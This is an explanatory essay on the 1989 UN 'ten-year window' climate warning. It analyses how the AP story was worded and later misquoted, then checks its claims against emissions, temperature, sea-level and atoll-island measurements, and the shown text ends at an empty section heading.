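# UN climate warnings with deadlines: the 1989 "ten-year window" and the forecasting record

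## The parts of a dated warning, and the UN bodies that issue them

Since at least the late 1980s, United Nations (UN) officials have warned that governments must act on climate change by a stated date to avoid serious harm. In June 1989 an official of the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), based in Nairobi, told the Associated Press that governments had ten years to solve the greenhouse effect before it went beyond human control. The greenhouse effect is the trapping of heat by carbon dioxide and other gases, which people add to the air mainly by burning coal, oil and gas. Many critics of climate policy now cite the interview as a standard example of a failed prediction. Others answer that the critics have misread the warning, or that it has come true. UN officials have since named other dates, and researchers have checked climate models' calculations against measured temperatures. Comparing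 these warnings and calculations requires knowing what kind of statement each one is and what authority the person making it had.

### What a dated warning contains

A complete dated warning has four parts: a condition, an action deadline (the date by which people must do something), a harm, and an impact date (the date by which the harm arrives). Suppose a harbour town's engineer tells the council, "Unless you raise the sea wall by 2030, the lower streets will flood every winter by 2060." The condition is that the council leaves the wall as it is, the action deadline is 2030, the harm is the yearly flooding, and the impact date is 2060. People who repeat a warning often drop one of these parts, which changes the claim.

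| Part left out | What remains | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | "The lower streets will flood every winter by 2060." | This is a flat forecast. If the council builds the wall and the streets stay dry, the engineer looks wrong, although the advice was sound. |
| Action deadline | "Unless you raise the sea wall, the lower streets will flood every winter by 2060." | The council may suppose that it can wait until the 2050s. |
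| Harm | "You have until 2030 to raise the sea wall." | Nobody can check this in 2031, because the engineer has named nothing that would happen. |
| Impact date | "Unless you raise the sea wall by 2030, the lower streets will flood every winter." | The claim never expires. A listener may also take 2030, the only date left, for the year of the flood. |

The mistake in the last row does the most harm. A listener who makes it will see dry streets in 2031 and conclude that the engineer was wrong, although the engineer never said what the streets would be like that year.

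Even the full sentence is hard to test, because it contains a conditional forecast ("if A happens, B will follow"), which can be tested only if A happens. Suppose the council does nothing and the floods come by 2060. The engineer was right that an unraised wall would fail, but the 2030 date remains untested, since a wall finished in 2040 might have worked just as well. To test the date directly, the council would have to build late and the town would have to flood anyway. An engineer can look at what happened in other towns, but there is only one global climate, so evidence for a deadline to act on it has to come largely from calculation.

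### Forecast, projection, scenario and warning

A forecast is a statement that something will happen, or has a given chance of happening, by a given time. *Annex VII* (2021), a glossary from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses published climate research, similarly defines a climate forecast as an estimate of how the climate will actually evolve from a particular starting state. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the UN's weather agency, issues a climate forecast every year. The WMO's *New report suggests more global temperature records ahead* (2026) gives a 75% chance that the average temperature of 2026–2030 will be more than 1.5°C above that of 1850–1900. Anyone can check this forecast after 2030. The agency revises the figure as conditions change. The WMO (2025) reported that it had put the chance for earlier five-year periods at 32%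 in 2023, 47% in 2024 and 70% in 2025. The 1.5°C limit in the 2015 Paris Agreement concerns warming over a longer period, typically twenty years, so a five-year average above that level would not by itself break it.

A scenario is an assumed path of future emissions that researchers feed into a climate model. The IPCC's glossary, *Annex I* (2023), states that scenarios "are neither predictions nor forecasts". The best-known example, RCP8.5, dates from 2011 and describes a century of heavy coal use without climate policy. A projection is a calculation of what the climate would do if emissions followed such a path. From RCP8.5, the IPCC's fifth assessment projected a best estimate of 4.3°C of warming by 2081–2100, with a likely range of 3.2–5.4°C, according to Carbon Brief's *Factcheck*. If emissions follow a lower path, warming will be lower too, and the physics behind the projection may still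 be correct.

People often confuse these terms. In May 2026 President Trump wrote that the UN's top climate committee had admitted that its RCP8.5 projections were wrong. FactCheck.org's *Trump Misrepresents Climate Change Scenarios* (2026) reports that an international group of scientists had in fact published a paper proposing new scenarios, the highest of which lies below RCP8.5, partly because clean energy had become cheaper and the outlook for coal had worsened. The climate scientist Katharine Hayhoe told the site that scenarios are "'what-if' pictures of the future". The IPCC pointed out that neither the paper nor the scenarios in its last assessment belonged to it. Trump's critics were right that RCP8.5 is a scenario, not a forecast. But some researchers and officials had treated it as the likely result of carrying on as usual, and that claim is a forecast that can fairly be judged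 as one.

The IPCC's scenarios differ little in their results over the next decade or two. When a projection comes out much the same under every scenario considered, a reader may reasonably judge it as a forecast. Kevin Trenberth, a climate scientist, was therefore stricter than necessary when he wrote that "there are no predictions by IPCC at all", in an article for *Nature*'s climate blog that HotWhopper (2013) reprinted.

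A warning differs from all of these because its speaker describes a harm in the hope that people will prevent it, as in the 1989 interview. If governments heed a warning, the harm may never arrive, and the forecast in the warning then can't be checked against events, which makes it harder to score than the WMO's 75%.

### Why the date for acting can come long before the harm

Smoke from a factory clears soon after the factory shuts, so a town can wait until the smoke is bad and still solve the problem. Carbon dioxide behaves differently. A large share of each year's emissions stays in the air and adds to what earlier years left there, and global temperature follows the running total. As a rough formula:

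warming from carbon dioxide ≈ *k* × all the carbon dioxide emitted so far

The constant *k* is called the transient climate response to cumulative CO2 emissions, and the IPCC usually expresses it in degrees per thousand billion tonnes of carbon. It combines how much of the emitted carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere with how strongly temperature responds to it. Because warming depends on total emissions over time, a country that halves its yearly emissions still adds to warming, but more slowly. The total stops growing only when net emissions reach zero. Some further warming or cooling may follow even then, and researchers have to allow for it, as well as for methane and other gases.

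*Why setting a climate deadline is dangerous* (Asayama, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019) traces how temperature limits came to be expressed as dates. The UN climate convention of 1992 committed governments to preventing "dangerous" interference with the climate but did not set a temperature limit. From the mid-1990s policymakers increasingly read "dangerous" as 2°C of warming, and the Paris Agreement added 1.5°C. Scientists then converted the temperatures into carbon budgets, the total carbon dioxide that people can still emit with a stated chance of staying under the limit, and finally into the years left before current emissions would use up a budget. Because this last step assumes that emissions stay at their current level, the date moves later if they fall.

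Asayama and colleagues think the conversion misleads the public. They argue that a countdown clock suggests a "cliff-edge", whereas the effects of climate change are more likely to be intermittent, slow and gradual, and that people who expect a sudden disaster may stop trusting the science when none comes. The objection is sound for carbon budgets, because a budget runs out when the world is about to pass a limit that governments chose, and a tonne emitted just after that date does about as much harm as one emitted just before it. The objection is weaker for tipping points, which the IPCC defines as critical thresholds beyond which a system reorganises, often abruptly or irreversibly. Such a threshold would set a physical deadline if somebody knew where it was.

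Sea level shows the gap between cause and harm most plainly. Oceans warm slowly and ice sheets melt slowly, so the water goes on rising for centuries after the air has stopped warming. Nauels, Nicholls and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-century global and regional sea-level rise commitments from cumulative greenhouse gas emissions*, measured this delay with a simplified climate model. They let greenhouse gas emissions follow a chosen path up to a certain year, dropped them abruptly to zero, and then followed the sea to 2300. Emissions up to 2020 alone commit the world to about 0.29 metres of rise by 2300, compared with 1995–2014 (likely range 0.20–0.41). On a path resembling current policies, the commitment grows with every decade of further emissions:

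| Emissions continue until | Committed rise by 2300 (metres) | Likely range |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 0.29 | 0.20–0.41 |
| 2030 | 0.37 | 0.25–0.52 |
| 2050 | 0.58 | 0.41–0.88 |
| 2070 | 0.84 | 0.57–1.38 |
| 2090 | 1.08 | 0.69–1.77 |

With the strongest cuts the study considers, the 2090 figure is 0.44 metres. The ranges are wide because the behaviour of ice sheets remains deeply uncertain, and a simplified model can reflect only the uncertainties in the more complex results used to calibrate it.

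If emissions follow the path resembling current policies, an official could therefore say in 2050 that it was probably too late to avoid half a metre of sea level rise, even though much of that rise would still lie ahead. The WMO's *Deep emission cuts before mid-century decisive* (2025) calls rising seas "irreversible on human time scales". But the table also supports Asayama and colleagues, because no single row marks the point at which everything is lost. Each deadline applies to a particular amount of rise, so an official who doesn't state the amount hasn't specified the harm.

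### Who speaks for "the UN"

Newspapers use "the UN" for several offices with different jobs. The Secretary-General heads the whole organisation, and the United Nations' *Media guidelines for United Nations officials* (2001) call the holder its "principal voice". A Secretary-General speaks as a political leader and relies on others for the science. António Guterres, who has made many of the best-known recent climate statements, leaves the post at the end of December 2026. Arab News' *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general* (2026) reported that in early December the Security Council had not yet agreed on a successor.

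UNEP runs environmental programmes and publishes reports, including a yearly measure of the emissions gap, the difference between what governments have pledged and what a temperature limit requires. Its staff also speak to journalists. The 2001 guidelines allow any member of the UN Secretariat to do so, but staff should keep to their own area of competence, give facts rather than opinions, and leave sensitive issues to authorised colleagues. Nobody may claim to speak for the Secretary-General without his consent. These rules came twelve years after the 1989 interview, so they do not show what the speaker was allowed to say. The United Nations' *UN Secretariat guidelines for the personal use of social media* (2023) requires current staff to comply with the 2001 guidelines.

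The climate convention is the 1992 treaty under which governments hold climate negotiations, including those that produced the Paris Agreement. Simon Stiell heads its secretariat. News outlets such as Puresource News call him the "U.N. climate chief". The title suggests more power than he has, because the governments that joined the treaty make its decisions and his office serves them.

UNEP and the WMO set up the IPCC in 1988. According to the IPCC, it has 195 member states, and its volunteer experts assess the published literature, now about 50,000 papers a year. It does no research, runs no models and takes no measurements. The experts write reports in several rounds of drafting and review, which governments then endorse. The IPCC (2024) explains that governments approve the Summary for Policymakers line by line, in consultation with the scientists who drafted the report. They adopt the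 longer Synthesis Report section by section, and accept the long chapters behind the summary without line-by-line discussion.

The line-by-line session matters because few people read the chapters. Hughes (2024) notes in *The Politics of Approval* that ministers' speeches, media coverage and UN reports repeat the summary's sentences. Critics say that governments use the session to soften the text. EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text* reports that major emitters and fossil fuel producers, including the United States, China and Saudi Arabia, weakened the message of the 2023 synthesis during its approval. A paper for an IPCC meeting on communication acknowledged that diplomatic compromise can add ambiguity, but said that approval otherwise makes the summary clearer and more faithful to the report. If the critics are right, the session causes the summary to understate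 the findings, whereas people usually allege that UN climate warnings exaggerate.

An interview goes through none of this. One person answers a reporter's questions, and the reporter chooses which words to print and which qualifications to cut. To reduce this risk, the communications strategy of the IPCC (2012) requires people who speak for it officially to keep to the approved reports and avoid anything that sounds like advocacy. This makes the panel slow to respond. The meeting paper notes that the panel cannot comment spontaneously on science once a report is out, although its authors and elected officials may do so as experts in their own right. In June 1989 the panel had no report to cite, since its first assessment appeared in 1990.

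Formal approval affects who is responsible if a warning turns out wrong, though approved sentences can be wrong and offhand remarks can be right. The IPCC and the governments that agreed to the wording are responsible for an error in a Summary for Policymakers. The speaker is responsible for an error in an interview, and the speaker's agency shares responsibility to the extent that it published the same claim or stood by it afterwards.

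## What was said in June 1989, and how it has been read since

Noel Brown, director of UNEP's New York office, gave an interview to the Associated Press (AP) on 28 June 1989. Late the next evening, the AP released *U.N. Predicts Disaster if Global Warming Not Checked* (1989), a story by its reporter Peter James Spielmann. None of the later writers discussed below cites a recording or transcript, so everything they attribute to Brown comes from Spielmann's reporting.

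Some readers have seen only part of the story, because a copy on the document-sharing site Issuu, with Spielmann's byline, stops after a paragraph about wheat. Two bloggers, one in 2016 and another in 2019, posted a text more than twice as long, and their copies match except for spacing and punctuation errors. Only the longer text includes the words about the ten years that Spielmann put in quotation marks, which are milder than the sentences that made the story famous.

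### What the story contains

Spielmann combined quotations from Brown, his own summaries of what Brown said, and figures that he credited to studies.

| Claim | Where it comes from | Date in the story |
|---|---|---|
| Rising seas could wipe out entire nations unless the warming trend reverses by 2000 | Spielmann's summary of Brown | 2000 for action, none for the harm |
| Governments have ten years to solve the greenhouse effect before it goes beyond human control | Spielmann's summary of Brown | About 1999 for action |
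| Seas will rise by up to three feet, enough to cover the Maldives | Spielmann's summary of Brown | None |
| A sixth of Bangladesh could flood, displacing a quarter of its 90 million people, and Egypt would lose a fifth of its arable land | A joint study by UNEP and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) | None |
| Protecting the US east coast alone would cost at least $100 billion | A UNEP estimate | None |
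| The drought conditions of the 1930s Dust Bowl would return to Canadian and US wheatlands, while Soviet harvests could boom | A study by UNEP and the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis | None |
| Temperature will rise by 1 to 7 degrees | Spielmann's summary of Brown | The next 30 years, so about 2019 |
| It is too late to stop a change of about 3 degrees | Partly Brown's quoted words; Spielmann supplied the number | None |
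| There is "an opportunity to start the stabilizing process" | Brown's quoted words | Within the next ten years |

The two sentences that people usually cite, about lost nations and the ten-year window, are both summaries. Spielmann may have reported Brown faithfully, but the quoted remark about the ten years is more cautious, because governments would have to do much less to start stabilising something than to solve the greenhouse effect or reverse a warming trend. Brown did use the word "reverse" when he asked whether people would be able to "reverse the process in time". Spielmann's opening sentence appears to combine that question with the ten years into a condition with a date.

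Brown probably meant that governments had ten years to begin cutting emissions. He is unlikely to have expected them to reverse the rise in temperature by 2000, because he also said that even the most conservative scientists thought it was too late to stop a change of about 3 degrees. Spielmann gave no unit, but he wrote that the planet was 9 degrees colder in the last ice age, which is about right in Fahrenheit, so Brown's 3 degrees is roughly 1.7°C. Brown added that "anything beyond that" would mean thinking about a significant rise in sea level, which implies that he expected serious flooding only after further warming.

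Later debate has mostly overlooked the story's only physical forecast with an impact date, a rise of 1 to 7°F in 30 years, or about 0.6 to 3.9°C by 2019. Spielmann's sentence is garbled, since he presents this very wide range as "the most conservative" estimate, but anyone can now check the forecast against temperature records.

### Where the figures came from

The flooding figures have no dates because of the way researchers produced them. In *Impacts of Future Sea Level Rise*, James Broadus of the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution called the usual method a "coloring book" approach. Researchers chose a hypothetical rise, coloured in the land it would flood on a map, and estimated the value of whatever stood there. They usually repeated this for several rises without saying how likely each one was, and Broadus wanted them to make forecasts with probabilities instead. A figure such as a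 sixth of Bangladesh therefore shows what a particular rise would flood, and readers need to know the size of that rise. Spielmann left it out, although the previous paragraph of his article mentioned three feet and most readers would assume the same number applied.

The fact-checking website Snopes tried to find the joint study. Its article *Did UN Official Say Nations Would Vanish If Global Warming Not Reversed* (2019) points to a UNEP and EPA report of May 1990, *Changing Climate and the Coast*, and supposes that Brown knew of the report's papers while they were still being written. The contributors estimated that a one-metre sea-level rise could flood 15% of Bangladesh, close to Spielmann's one-sixth. But they estimated that 20% of Egypt's farmland lies below two metres, so Spielmann's figure of a fifth of Egypt's arable land may correspond to a rise about twice the three feet in his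 story.

An older book is at least as good a candidate. In 1986, three years before Brown's interview, the two agencies published the proceedings of a conference they had convened together, *Effects of changes in stratospheric ozone and global climate*, edited by James Titus. It included a paper by Broadus and four colleagues on rising seas in Egypt and Bangladesh, the two countries Spielmann names.

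Whichever study Spielmann used, the numbers were less settled than his story suggests. Broadus later estimated that a one-metre rise in sea level would flood 7% of Bangladesh's habitable land and 12% of Egypt's. Stjepan Keckes, who directed UNEP's work on oceans and coasts, told the Los Angeles Times (*Global Warming Likely to Produce New Boat People*) that a three-foot rise would affect about 28 million people in Bangladesh. Spielmann's figure, a quarter of 90 million, is about 22 million.

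Keckes's interview also includes the missing condition for the $100 billion, which was the cost of protecting the east coast against a three-foot rise in sea level. Broadus reports that the EPA's 1988 estimate for a one-metre rise was $73–111 billion to protect densely developed areas nationwide. Either UNEP relied on a different calculation, or someone narrowed the area from the whole country to the east coast when repeating the figure.

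Spielmann's claim about the Maldives is the weakest of the set. According to the 1990 report, a rise of two metres could flood more than half of the populated islands there. A three-foot rise is less than half as much, so it would not have covered the country, though it would have left people far more exposed to storm surges. Spielmann gave neither a year nor an amount of warming for the Dust Bowl claim, so it can't be checked.

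Some researchers at the time did attach dates to sea level rise. Broadus cites Raper and colleagues' (1988) best guess for the global rise. Milliman, Broadus and Gable (1989), in *Environmental and economic implications of rising sea level and subsiding deltas*, worked out extreme cases for two deltas where the land is also sinking.

| Estimate | Rise | By |
|---|---|---|
| Raper and colleagues, best guess | 0.12–0.18 m | 2030 |
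| Broadus, worst case for Egypt and Bangladesh | 1 m | 2050 |
| IPCC in 1990, high emissions | 0.66 m (range 0.31–1.1 m) | 2100 |
| Milliman and colleagues, upper values for the Nile and Bengal deltas | 3.3 m and 4.5 m | 2100 |
| Brown, in Spielmann's summary | up to 0.9 m | no date |

Brown's three feet lies in the upper part of the IPCC range that the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather gave Snopes, so it was a high but respectable number if Brown had 2100 in mind. In its 1990 chapter on coasts, the IPCC noted that a few of the impact studies it cited had assumed faster rises than its own climate scientists projected. In April 1990, the Los Angeles Times article *Havoc to S.F. Bay Possible Due to Big Rise in Seas* described one metre over the next century as a worst case and mentioned recent research that predicted only about a foot.

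The EPA took a similarly long view. D. Warner North, who chaired the scientific panel that reviewed its draft reports, wrote in *EPA's Draft Reports to Congress on Global Warming* (1990) that the agency had considered sea-level rises of one to two metres and spread the costs of adapting over fifty years to a century. He thought the United States could cope with most of the effects, but that poor countries and those with much low-lying land might face far more serious threats.

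### Why ten years

The papers in the 1990 report contain no ten-year window. Snopes concluded that the claim about 2000 does not seem to originate in any UN report. It asked UNEP where the claim came from, but the published article includes no answer. Brown said "we say" when he spoke of the ten years, which suggests that he thought he was giving UNEP's view. Snopes does not mention UNEP's *The State of the World Environment 1989* (1989), which would be a natural place to look for the claim because climate change was one of the two topics UNEP covered in depth that year.

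Deadlines around the turn of the century were already part of climate diplomacy. From 27 to 30 June 1988, a year before the interview, Canada hosted a conference in Toronto on the changing atmosphere, with money from UNEP and the WMO. According to the proceedings, *The Changing Atmosphere* (1989), 341 delegates came from 46 countries, including 73 physical scientists and 118 senior officials and advisers. Of the delegates, 204 were North American. In a foreword, the conference director, H.L. Ferguson, gave four reasons for holding the meeting then: the projected size and speed of the changes in the atmosphere, the likelihood that people could not undo them within decades, the risk of serious and perhaps catastrophic harm, and the slowness with which governments tended to respond to environmental problems. Together, these are reasons for governments to act long before the damage is visible.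 The delegates called for the world to cut carbon dioxide emissions to about 20% below their 1988 level by 2005 as a first goal.

Spielmann also reported that UNEP hoped for a scientific plan of action by the end of 1990 and a climate treaty by 1992, and that delegates from 103 nations had agreed in Nairobi in May to open negotiations the following year. On 22 December 1989 the UN General Assembly agreed to draft the treaty and to hold a conference in Brazil in 1992 at which governments could adopt it, according to *Global warming ignites Assembly action; Brazil will host 1992 conference*. That schedule would have left most of the 1990s for putting the treaty into effect. Brown's ten years may have been only a round number for the decade in which he expected governments to act. No source shows that he or his colleagues calculated the figure.

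### Three readings

People who quote the story attribute three different claims to Brown:

- **Reading A:** Rising seas would destroy entire nations by 2000.
- **Reading B:** Unless the warming trend reversed by 2000, rising seas could destroy entire nations at some later date, which he did not state.
- **Reading C:** After about 2000, the greenhouse effect would be beyond human control.

The text does not support reading A. In Spielmann's opening sentence, "by the year 2000" belongs to the condition, "if the global warming trend is not reversed". Reading A would also make little sense, because governments could not have until 2000 to prevent the sea from swallowing nations by that year. Elsewhere in the story, Brown discusses warming over the next thirty years and treats a significant rise in sea level as still to come.

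Reading A is still an easy mistake, because the sentence gives no impact date and readers can take the year 2000 for one. UNEP officials had also encouraged short time scales. In 1987 Keckes told AP that rising seas would wash away entire countries within 30 years (NZPA-AP, *Seas will wash away countries in 30 years*), a deadline that passed in 2017. He gave no such date in his Los Angeles Times interview, where he spoke of "loss of nations" but complained that people treated the threat as distant and so felt able to wait.

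Reading B follows the grammar of the opening sentence, but it gives no date for the impact. The studies would suggest some time after 2050 and Keckes's 1987 remark would suggest 2017, but Brown's quoted words don't settle it. The word "could" loosens the claim further, because Brown would not be wrong if the impact never came. The fear was common at the time, and people usually voiced it without a date. At a meeting in the Marshall Islands that UNEP co-sponsored, President Amata Kabua said that it was "truly frightening to think that our ocean will turn against us", according to NZPA-Reuter's *Sea rise worries Pacific nations*. His islands stand little more than a metre above the water.

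Reading C comes from the story's third sentence, where "beyond human control" can mean two things. It might mean that after 2000 nothing people did would affect the climate. That would be false, since further warming depends mainly on further emissions, which people can still reduce. Or it might mean that after 2000 people could no longer prevent some particular harm. This is more reasonable, and it fits Brown's remark that 3 degrees of change was already unavoidable, but he would have needed to name the harm and its size. Together, the two remarks show that he thought some warming could no longer be stopped, more would follow if governments delayed, and the 1990s were the time to begin.

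Brown could have held readings B and C together, with loss of control after 2000 leading to the loss of nations later. Spielmann's text supports that combination better than it supports either claim alone. Both claims rest on summaries, however, and Brown's quoted words alone give a weaker warning, that there was an opportunity within ten years to start stabilising the process.

### How people have used the story since

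The blogger who posted the 2016 copy believed the warning. Above the copy, he wrote that in 1989 the world had ten years to avert disaster, and added "Here we are!" This is reading C, in which the deadline was missed and the trouble is under way.

In 2019 mostly sceptics were passing the story around. Prophecy Update's *U.N. Predicts Disaster If Global Warming Not Checked* (2019) reposted it on 22 September with "By The Year 2000" added to the end of the headline. The added words could give the date of the disaster (reading A) or the deadline for checking the warming (reading B). The Western Journal's *Flashback to 1989* was more accurate. It told readers that after the ten-year window "the fate of the Earth is sealed", a dramatic form of reading C, and that Brown had predicted doomsday if nobody addressed global warming by 2000, which is close to reading B.

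In a check published on 20 September 2019, Snopes rated the claim "Correct Attribution". Its explanation adopts reading B. It faults AP for a somewhat imprecise story that led some outlets to think nations would be under water in 2000, and for mixing the findings of government studies with Brown's own views, which it says were not the consensus. It also notes that Brown was not a climate scientist. These criticisms are fair, but Snopes made a similar mistake. It put Spielmann's opening sentence in quotation marks as words that an official "said", when AP had printed them as a summary. The evidence supports a narrower verdict, that AP attributed the statement to Brown and nobody has produced his exact words.

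The rating was also misused. In September 2020 The Auto Channel (2020) reprinted parts of the story, told readers that Snopes had confirmed the claim was accurate, and then revealed that the article dated from 1989. Snopes had confirmed only that an official made the statement. The Auto Channel did describe the timing correctly, as a ten-year period for action that ended in about 2000.

On 23 September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that a UN official had warned in 1989 that "within a decade, entire nations could be wiped off the map" as the planet warmed, according to the machine-made transcript published by the UN. He added, "Not happening." This is reading A. Trump kept the nations and the ten years but left out the condition, so he presented the decade Brown had given governments to act as the decade in which the nations would vanish. He had just cited a 1982 statement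 by UNEP's executive director, Mostafa Tolba, and went on to say that all such UN predictions were wrong.

Two days after the speech, AP published a fact check, *Trump called climate change a 'con job' at the United Nations* (Walling and Borenstein, 2025). It covered his statements about wind power, coal, the Paris Agreement and cows, but not the 1989 quotation, although that came from AP itself. It therefore did not tell readers that Trump had altered the wording.

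Other writers answered Trump mostly by arguing that the harm had arrived. *Trump delivers dumbest climate speech of all time*, in the climate politics newsletter Heated, replied "Yeah, it is happening" and pointed to Tuvalu, Kiribati and Fiji and to a new Australian visa for people leaving because of climate change. The physicist Cormac O'Raifeartaigh drew on that newsletter for his Irish Times column *We're being conned about climate change*. He corrected the quotation by restoring the condition that Trump had removed, though he wrote "halted" where Spielmann had written "reversed". He then said that the prediction "has proved accurate", because rising seas were forcing the populations of island nations such as Tuvalu and Fiji to evacuate.

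O'Raifeartaigh was right about the wording but claimed too much about the outcome. On his reading (reading B), the warning concerns the loss of entire nations, and both countries he names still exist. People leaving an island is a sign that the harm may be coming, and the warning arguably looks more plausible than it did in 1989. But Brown gave no date for the loss, so neither Tuvalu's survival in 2025 nor the departure of some of its people settles whether the warning was correct on reading B.

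## What has been measured since 1989

Most parts of Spielmann's story concern things that scientists measure, including emissions, temperature, sea level and the size of islands.

### The condition

The warning applied only if the warming trend had not reversed by 2000. Neither the trend nor the emissions behind it had reversed by then. *Global Carbon Budget 2025* (Friedlingstein, 2026) puts carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels and cement at 22.2 billion tonnes in 1989, 22.7 billion in 1990 and 25.5 billion in 2000. *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (Forster, Walsh and colleagues, 2026) gives a preliminary 38.9 billion tonnes for 2025 on the same basis. Emissions were therefore 12% above their 1990 level in 2000 and 71% above it in 2025. The Toronto delegates of 1988 had wanted a cut of about 20% by 2005, but fossil emissions had risen by 35% by that year.

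The one real interruption to emissions growth in the 1990s, a fall of about 3% in 1992, had little to do with climate policy. *Global carbon budget* (2026), from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, links it to the break-up of the Soviet Union. Another small fall is likely this year. The Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) projects a drop of 0.4%, to 38.2 billion tonnes, partly because the Iran conflict has cut oil use. That total allows for the carbon dioxide that cement slowly reabsorbs, so it is not comparable with the 38.9 billion above. Including deforestation and other land-use changes, the project expects a record 43.3 billion tonnes.

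Warming follows the running total of emissions, so the yearly figures understate what has happened. Friedlingstein's table adds up to about 780 billion tonnes of fossil carbon dioxide from 1850 to 1989 and about 1,065 billion from 1990 to 2024. Nearly three-fifths of that total was therefore emitted after Brown's interview.

However, the condition as AP printed it was almost certain to be met, because no climate policy could have reversed the warming trend by 2000. Even if governments had ended all emissions in 1990, the temperature would have roughly levelled off and fallen only very slowly. A more reasonable test, based on Brown's quoted words, is whether governments used the 1990s to start stabilising the climate. They adopted a climate treaty in 1992 and, in 1997, the Kyoto Protocol, which set emission limits for industrialised countries. On paper they had started, but global emissions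 kept rising.

### Warming and sea level

Because 1989 was a cool year, comparing it with a single later year exaggerates the warming since then, and five-year averages are safer. In NASA's global temperature record, the average for 1998–2002 was about 0.14°C above the 1987–1991 average, and the average for 2021–2025 was about 0.7°C above it. Forster and colleagues put human-caused warming since pre-industrial times at 1.37°C in 2025, rising at 0.27°C per decade. WMO's *State of the climate in 2026* (2026) reports about 1.47°C for January to September 2026, when a strong El Niño, a natural warming of the Pacific, added to the heat.

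The story forecast a rise of 1 to 7°F within 30 years. In NASA's record, the temperature rose about 0.56°C, or 1.0°F, between the five years around 1989 and the five years around 2019. Comparing only 1989 and 2019 gives 1.3°F. The forecast was right, but only at the very bottom of a range wide enough to include a catastrophic rise.

The satellite record of sea level begins in 1993, so the rise since 1989 has to be estimated. Forster and colleagues give the global rise up to 2025 from several starting years: 137 millimetres since 1971, 109 since 1993 and 70 since 2006. The differences between these figures give an average rise of about 1.3 millimetres a year from 1971 to 1993 and 3.0 a year from 1993 to 2006. If the sea rose steadily within each period, the totals since the interview are as follows.

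| | 1989 to 2000 | 1989 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly fossil carbon dioxide emissions | +15% | +75% |
| Global temperature (five-year averages) | about +0.14°C | about +0.7°C |
| Global sea level | about +2.6 cm | about +11 cm |
| Share of Brown's three feet (91 cm) | 3% | one-eighth |

The least certain part is the stretch before 1993, but it contributes only about half a centimetre.

At the average rate since 2006, 3.7 millimetres a year, the sea would take a little over two centuries to rise the remaining 80 centimetres, but it will probably take less time because the rise is speeding up. According to a policy brief from the same indicators project, the IGCC, the sea is now rising more than twice as fast as in the late twentieth century. The cautious estimates of the 1980s have been fairly accurate. Raper and colleagues' best guess in 1988 was a rise of 12 to 18 centimetres by 2030,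 and at the current rate the rise since 1989 will be about 13 centimetres by then.

### The size of atoll islands

Global average sea level is not enough to determine whether nations are disappearing, because the islands most at risk change shape as the water rises. An atoll is a ring of coral reef around a lagoon, and its islands are piles of sand and gravel that waves have thrown up from the reef. Storms and currents keep moving that material, so an island can lose land on one shore and gain it on another.

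Researchers measure changes in an island's area by tracing its edge, usually the line where vegetation begins, on old aerial photographs and recent satellite images. *Patterns of island change and persistence offer alternate adaptation pathways for atoll nations* (Kench, Ford and Owen, 2018) covers 101 islands in Tuvalu between 1971 and 2014. Local sea level rose by about 3.9 millimetres a year, twice the global average at the time, but Tuvalu's total land area grew by 73.5 hectares, or 2.9%. About three-quarters of the islands grew and about a quarter shrank, and land area increased in eight of the country's nine atolls.

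Studies of other atolls have found similar results to those in Tuvalu. Virginie Duvat's 2019 paper, *A global assessment of atoll island planform changes over the past decades*, pooled existing studies of 709 islands on 30 atolls in the Pacific and Indian Oceans. She found that 88.6% of the islands were stable or had grown and 11.4% had shrunk. No atoll had lost land overall, and no island larger than ten hectares had shrunk. The studies span different decades and cover the Indian Ocean thinly, so the percentages describe only the islands that researchers mapped.

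Spielmann's story said three feet of water would cover the Maldives. The best evidence on what has happened there is a satellite comparison, *Global-scale changes in the area of atoll islands during the 21st century* (Holdaway, Ford and Owen, 2021). It found that land area on 221 atolls rose by 6.1% between 2000 and 2017. Most of the gain was in the Maldives and the South China Sea, where people have been building land by dredging sand onto reefs. The larger total for the Maldives is therefore little evidence of how its natural islands cope with a rising sea. It does show that a government with the money and sand to build land can do so faster than the sea has so far removed it.

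Land loss has been worse in the Solomon Islands, where the sea has recently risen much faster than the global average. *Interactions between sea-level rise and wave exposure on reef island dynamics in the Solomon Islands* (Albert et al., 2016) compared images of 33 islands from 1947 to 2014. Five islands with vegetation had vanished, and six more had severely eroding shorelines. Erosion had destroyed villages at two sites, and the residents had moved. Wave exposure strongly affected the erosion, so the researchers did not attribute it to sea level alone. Nobody lived permanently on the five lost islands, and the country as a whole is mountainous. Still, these losses are the clearest case of what Brown had in mind, though on a much smaller scale.

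### Why stable islands may still become unlivable

The studies of island area measure an island's outline and not its height, so they cannot show that the threat was imaginary, although sceptics often cite them as proof. Whether people can live on an island depends on more than its area, because waves can wash over one that has lost no land.

Atoll islands can also lose their fresh water. Rain that soaks into the ground forms a thin layer of fresh groundwater floating on salt water. When waves wash over the land, salt water seeps into this layer, which can take months or years to recover. In *Most atolls will be uninhabitable by the mid-21st century because of sea-level rise exacerbating wave-driven flooding*, Storlazzi and colleagues (2018) measured waves and groundwater on Roi-Namur, in the Marshall Islands, and modelled the effects of a higher sea. They projected that if emissions stayed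 high, waves would wash over most atoll islands every year by the middle of the century, too often for the groundwater to recover. With lower emissions, this would happen later.

In *Coral reef islands can accrete vertically in response to sea level rise*, Masselink, Beetham and Kench (2020) tested a scale model of an island in Tuvalu in a laboratory wave tank. When they raised the water, waves washed over the model and left gravel on top, so the island grew higher. This probably also happens on real islands that have a healthy reef to supply the gravel and no sea walls in the way. But waves that dump gravel on an island also make it a poor place for a house, a garden or a runway. Masselink and colleagues studied whether the land will survive, while Storlazzi and colleagues studied whether people can go on living on it as they do now, so the two studies disagree less than their titles suggest.

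Tuvaluans already live with some of these difficulties. They get most of their water from rainwater tanks, and the government declared a state of emergency in 2011 because of a drought. In March 2015, waves from Cyclone Pam temporarily displaced about 45% of the population. Neither event shows that the country is becoming uninhabitable, and the drought was unrelated to sea level. But each centimetre of sea level rise makes cyclone waves start from a higher level.

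### Whether people are being "forced to evacuate"

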